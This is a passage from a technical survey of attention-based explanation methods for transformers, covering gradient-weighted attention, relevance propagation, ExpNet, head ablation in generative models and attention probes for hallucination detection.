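A simplified example, with the attention weight in place of R, shows what the gradient adds. Suppose one head gives 0.5 each to "superb" and "awful" in a mixed review, and the gradients for the label "positive" are 0.3 and −0.3. A heatmap of raw attention shades both words equally. Multiplying each weight by its gradient and setting negative products to 0 gives scores of 0.15 and 0 for "positive". If the gradients are reversed for "negative", the scores are 0 and 0.15. A developer can therefore see the evidence for either label, but the heatmap for one label does not show the evidence against it.

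Most of the numerical evidence comes from image classification. Chefer and colleagues masked the highest-scoring pixels first and measured the area under the accuracy curve, which is lower when accuracy falls faster. Their method scored 17.0, rollout 20.1 and the raw weights of the last layer 24.0. Their formula still scored 18.0 when applied to the last layer alone, so most of the improvement over raw attention came from gradients and relevance, not from combining layers.

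For text, they used a BERT classifier and film reviews in which people had marked the evidence. Their scores agreed with the marks better than those of the other methods they tested, whether they selected 10 tokens or 80. Liu and colleagues' sign test is better evidence of faithfulness. A similar method failed it least often among transformers, but the test used questions about pictures.

### Passing the score backwards

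The relevance scores R come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back one layer at a time. If an output of 3 is the sum of 2 and 1, the first input receives a relevance of 2 and the second receives 1. LRP then divides each share in the layer below. The relevances in every layer are meant to add up to the output score.

Two kinds of step in a transformer make relevance difficult to propagate. First, a residual connection may add two large numbers that nearly cancel. If 100 and −99 add up to 1, their relevances are also 100 and −99, and such values can grow from layer to layer. Second, attention multiplies a weight by a vector, and both depend on the input. For 0.5 × 4 = 2, the usual rule gives each factor the full relevance of 2, so the total doubles. Chefer and colleagues rescale the relevances at both kinds of step to keep the total constant.

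Earlier versions covered only part of the network. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* traced back only as far as the attention heads, not to the words, because it aimed to rank heads. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions for transformers also left out the MLP blocks.

AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, adds rules for the multiplications inside attention and for other steps that earlier versions of LRP had not handled. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes an efficient form of the calculation, which runs one backward pass with modified rules at the nonlinear steps and multiplies the result by the input. Unlike raw attention weights, the scores can be negative, and they reflect both how much attention each token gets and what its vector contributes.

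Including more of the computation doesn't guarantee a better explanation. In *There is More to Attention*, Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025) compared AttnLRP with rollout on photographs of Mexican buildings. When they removed the highest-scoring parts of an image first, AttnLRP did slightly better (0.315 against 0.345, lower is better). When they added these parts first, it did much worse (0.552 against 0.848, higher is better), though its results varied greatly between images. The comparison comes from the developers of a rival method and provides little evidence about text, but it shows that two tests can favour different methods on the same images.

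The scores also depend on the rule the designer chooses for dividing relevance. Sarpong and Commey note that in one simple class of networks, a common version of LRP gives the same result as multiplying the gradient by the input. Outside such cases, different rules can divide the same output differently. Relevance may also disagree with the effect of removing a word, which *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines.

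### Learning which attention patterns people would mark

All these methods use a fixed formula. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) instead trained a small network, ExpNet, to convert BERT's attention into word scores, without changing BERT. For each token, ExpNet receives 24 attention weights from BERT's last layer: in each of the 12 heads, the weight that the classification token gives to that token and the weight that the token gives to the classification token. A hidden layer of 16 units turns these into a score between 0 and 1.

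ExpNet needs token-level labels, so it doesn't solve the problem of having only sentence labels. Mihaila used human labels for HateXplain and had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet label the tokens in the training sentences for SST-2 (film-review sentences) and CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical). He trained ExpNet on two of the tasks and tested it on the third, where people had labeled the tokens in the test sentences. The table gives F1 for agreement with those human labels.

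| Source of the word scores | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.339 | 0.355 | 0.372 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.350 | 0.354 | 0.391 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

ExpNet did best on tasks it was not trained on, which is useful when only other tasks have word labels. Gradient and relevance methods did little better than raw attention here, and rollout did worse than chance on SST-2. On CoLA, marking words at random beat all 12 established methods. ExpNet's score on CoLA has a margin of error of 0.079, so its lead over random marking is uncertain.

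Part of ExpNet's lead in F1 may come from its threshold, which let it mark every token that scored above 0.5, while the other methods had to mark the same number of tokens in every sentence of a dataset. On a measure that depends only on how tokens are ranked, some gradient-based methods did slightly better than ExpNet on CoLA and HateXplain.

Mihaila tested agreement with people, not faithfulness, and one of his results shows that attention weights can match human judgments without affecting the model's output. On HateXplain, a version of ExpNet that used only the weights from each token to the classification token scored 0.503, higher than the full ExpNet. In the last layer, those weights affect only the final vectors of the other tokens, and BERT's output layer uses only the classification token's vector. The weights that best predicted human marks therefore had no influence on BERT's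 classification, contrary to Mihaila's suggestion that offensive tokens influence it directly through this attention.

### Changing heads in generative models

A text classifier makes one prediction per text, whereas a generative model makes one for every token it produces. Anyone presenting a heatmap for a generated answer therefore has to specify which output token it explains. Most of the recent attempts to test attention in generative models change part of the network and examine the effect on its output.

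Kadem and Zheng review experiments in which researchers switch off or rescale whole attention heads. In their account, Basile and colleagues (2025) identified heads by the vocabulary that best described their output, such as words for countries or colours. Switching off the "country" heads made a model worse at geography questions but not at others. Suppressing 32 heads linked to toxic language reduced toxic output by 34% to 51%, far more than suppressing randomly chosen heads did.

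These results show that particular heads affect behaviour, which a heatmap can't establish. But switching off a head removes both its attention weights and the vectors they multiply. The head may be essential because of what it adds to the text's hidden states, even if its largest weight falls on a sink. Kadem and Zheng also warn that other heads may take over when one is missing, that one head can have several functions, and that switching off a head can put the network into a state it never reaches in normal use.

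Dangal and Shakya changed only the attention weights to test whether articles, prepositions and punctuation marks help language models keep track of earlier text. They added a constant δ to the attention score of every such token before the softmax, in all heads and layers. They first checked that this shifted attention toward those tokens. With δ = 2, the average weight on them at a distance of five positions rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B.

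| Model | Random seeds | Effect of the added attention |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Worse, by up to 5.0 points |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Between +2.8 points (15 tokens away) and −1.5 points (40 tokens away) |

In OPT-1.3B, gains at short distances and losses at longer ones roughly cancelled out. More attention to these tokens did not reliably help any of the four models. The result is preliminary because the LLaMA experiments used only two seeds and nobody checked whether attention also changed at the longer distances.

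The tokens themselves did have an effect. When Dangal and Shakya inserted commas at approximate clause boundaries, GPT-2's probability for a word 80 tokens later fell by 0.007, compared with 0.029 when they inserted random words at random places. They conclude that such tokens help through what their hidden states contain rather than through the attention they receive. This is plausible, but the random words were also in worse positions, which could explain some of the difference.

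Dangal and Shakya's last argument is weaker because their own figures contradict it. In a test of recalling a name from 80 tokens earlier in the text, OPT-1.3B scored 84.0% and LLaMA-3.2-1B scored 58.5%. They say this is the opposite of what the decline in attention would predict. But attention at that distance had fallen by 82% in OPT and 90% in LLaMA, so the model whose attention fell less also scored higher.

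Attention again does better in translation. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, fed word scores from a trained translation model into the attention of an untrained one. Attention was among the three methods that most improved the new model's translations, ahead of integrated gradients and several other gradient methods. However, they used the target translation to compute the scores, so the scores may have passed on information about the answer. The experiment measures how useful the scores are to another network, much like Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with borrowed weights.

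### Attention probes

Sentence labels now also train small classifiers on top of large language models. A probe is a classifier that uses another network's hidden states as its input and leaves that network unchanged. An attention probe pools the states with a learned vector q and scores them with another, v:

α_j = exp(q · h_j) / Σ_k exp(q · h_k)

z = Σ_j α_j (v · h_j)

This is attention pooling with a linear output layer, and one label per text is enough to train it. The probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) passes each hidden state through a small network, then sums the outputs of several such heads. The paper credits the single-head version to Kantamneni and colleagues (2025). As in other classifiers of this form, the contribution α_j (v · h_j) is better to display than α_j alone.

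*ReLope* (2026) uses such a probe to predict whether a model that reads text and images will answer correctly. The probe's q starts near zero, so the initial weights are almost equal. The derivative given earlier, α_j (s_j − z), is then positive for any token whose support for the correct label is above average, so training favours those tokens. Because the language model stays frozen, training the probe can't change the model's hidden states, whereas training a BiLSTM classifier can change its own. However, the language model's states are already mixed from its own training.

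Pooling can make a large difference to a classifier's accuracy. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its hidden states while it reasoned. An attention probe was right 87.98% of the time and a linear probe 31.85%. The same attention probe trained on random labels reached 28.24%, no better than chance, which suggests that the successful probe extracted the answer from the hidden states instead of computing it. This control supports the probe's predictions, but it doesn't test the attention weights on individual tokens.

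Multiple instance learning seems well suited to detecting false statements in a model's output. Suppose a model writes "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1876 and won two Nobel Prizes." The year should be 1867, and that one error is enough for the label "contains a false statement", just as one wrong word is enough for the writing tutor's label. An ordinary attention probe can learn from such labels, but its weighted average doesn't enforce the rule that one false claim is enough. A developer could enforce it by adding Rei and Søgaard's loss on the highest token score.

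Even then, the highlighting might not fall on the incorrect year. A generative model processes text from left to right, so the hidden state at "Warsaw" can't contain the year that follows. States before the year can at most show that the model is likely to get it wrong. The state at "1876" and every later state can contain the year, so the probe may find the clearest sign of the error at the full stop.

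*Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) compared probes applied to the prompt before the model answers with probes applied to the finished answer. Early probes trained on graded targets did about as well as late probes trained on yes-or-no labels, even though the model had not yet written any false words for the early probes to detect. A probe can evidently recognise a doubtful answer from the question alone, so its accuracy on whole answers is no evidence that its attention weights will locate the error.

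The figures for *Reasoning Theater* and for the hallucination probes measure verdicts on whole texts, not scores for individual tokens. To check the token scores, a developer can have people mark the false words in a few hundred answers and compute MAP, as Rei and Søgaard did for learner errors. Replacing "1876" with "1867" and rerunning the model and the probe would show whether the verdict depended on the year.
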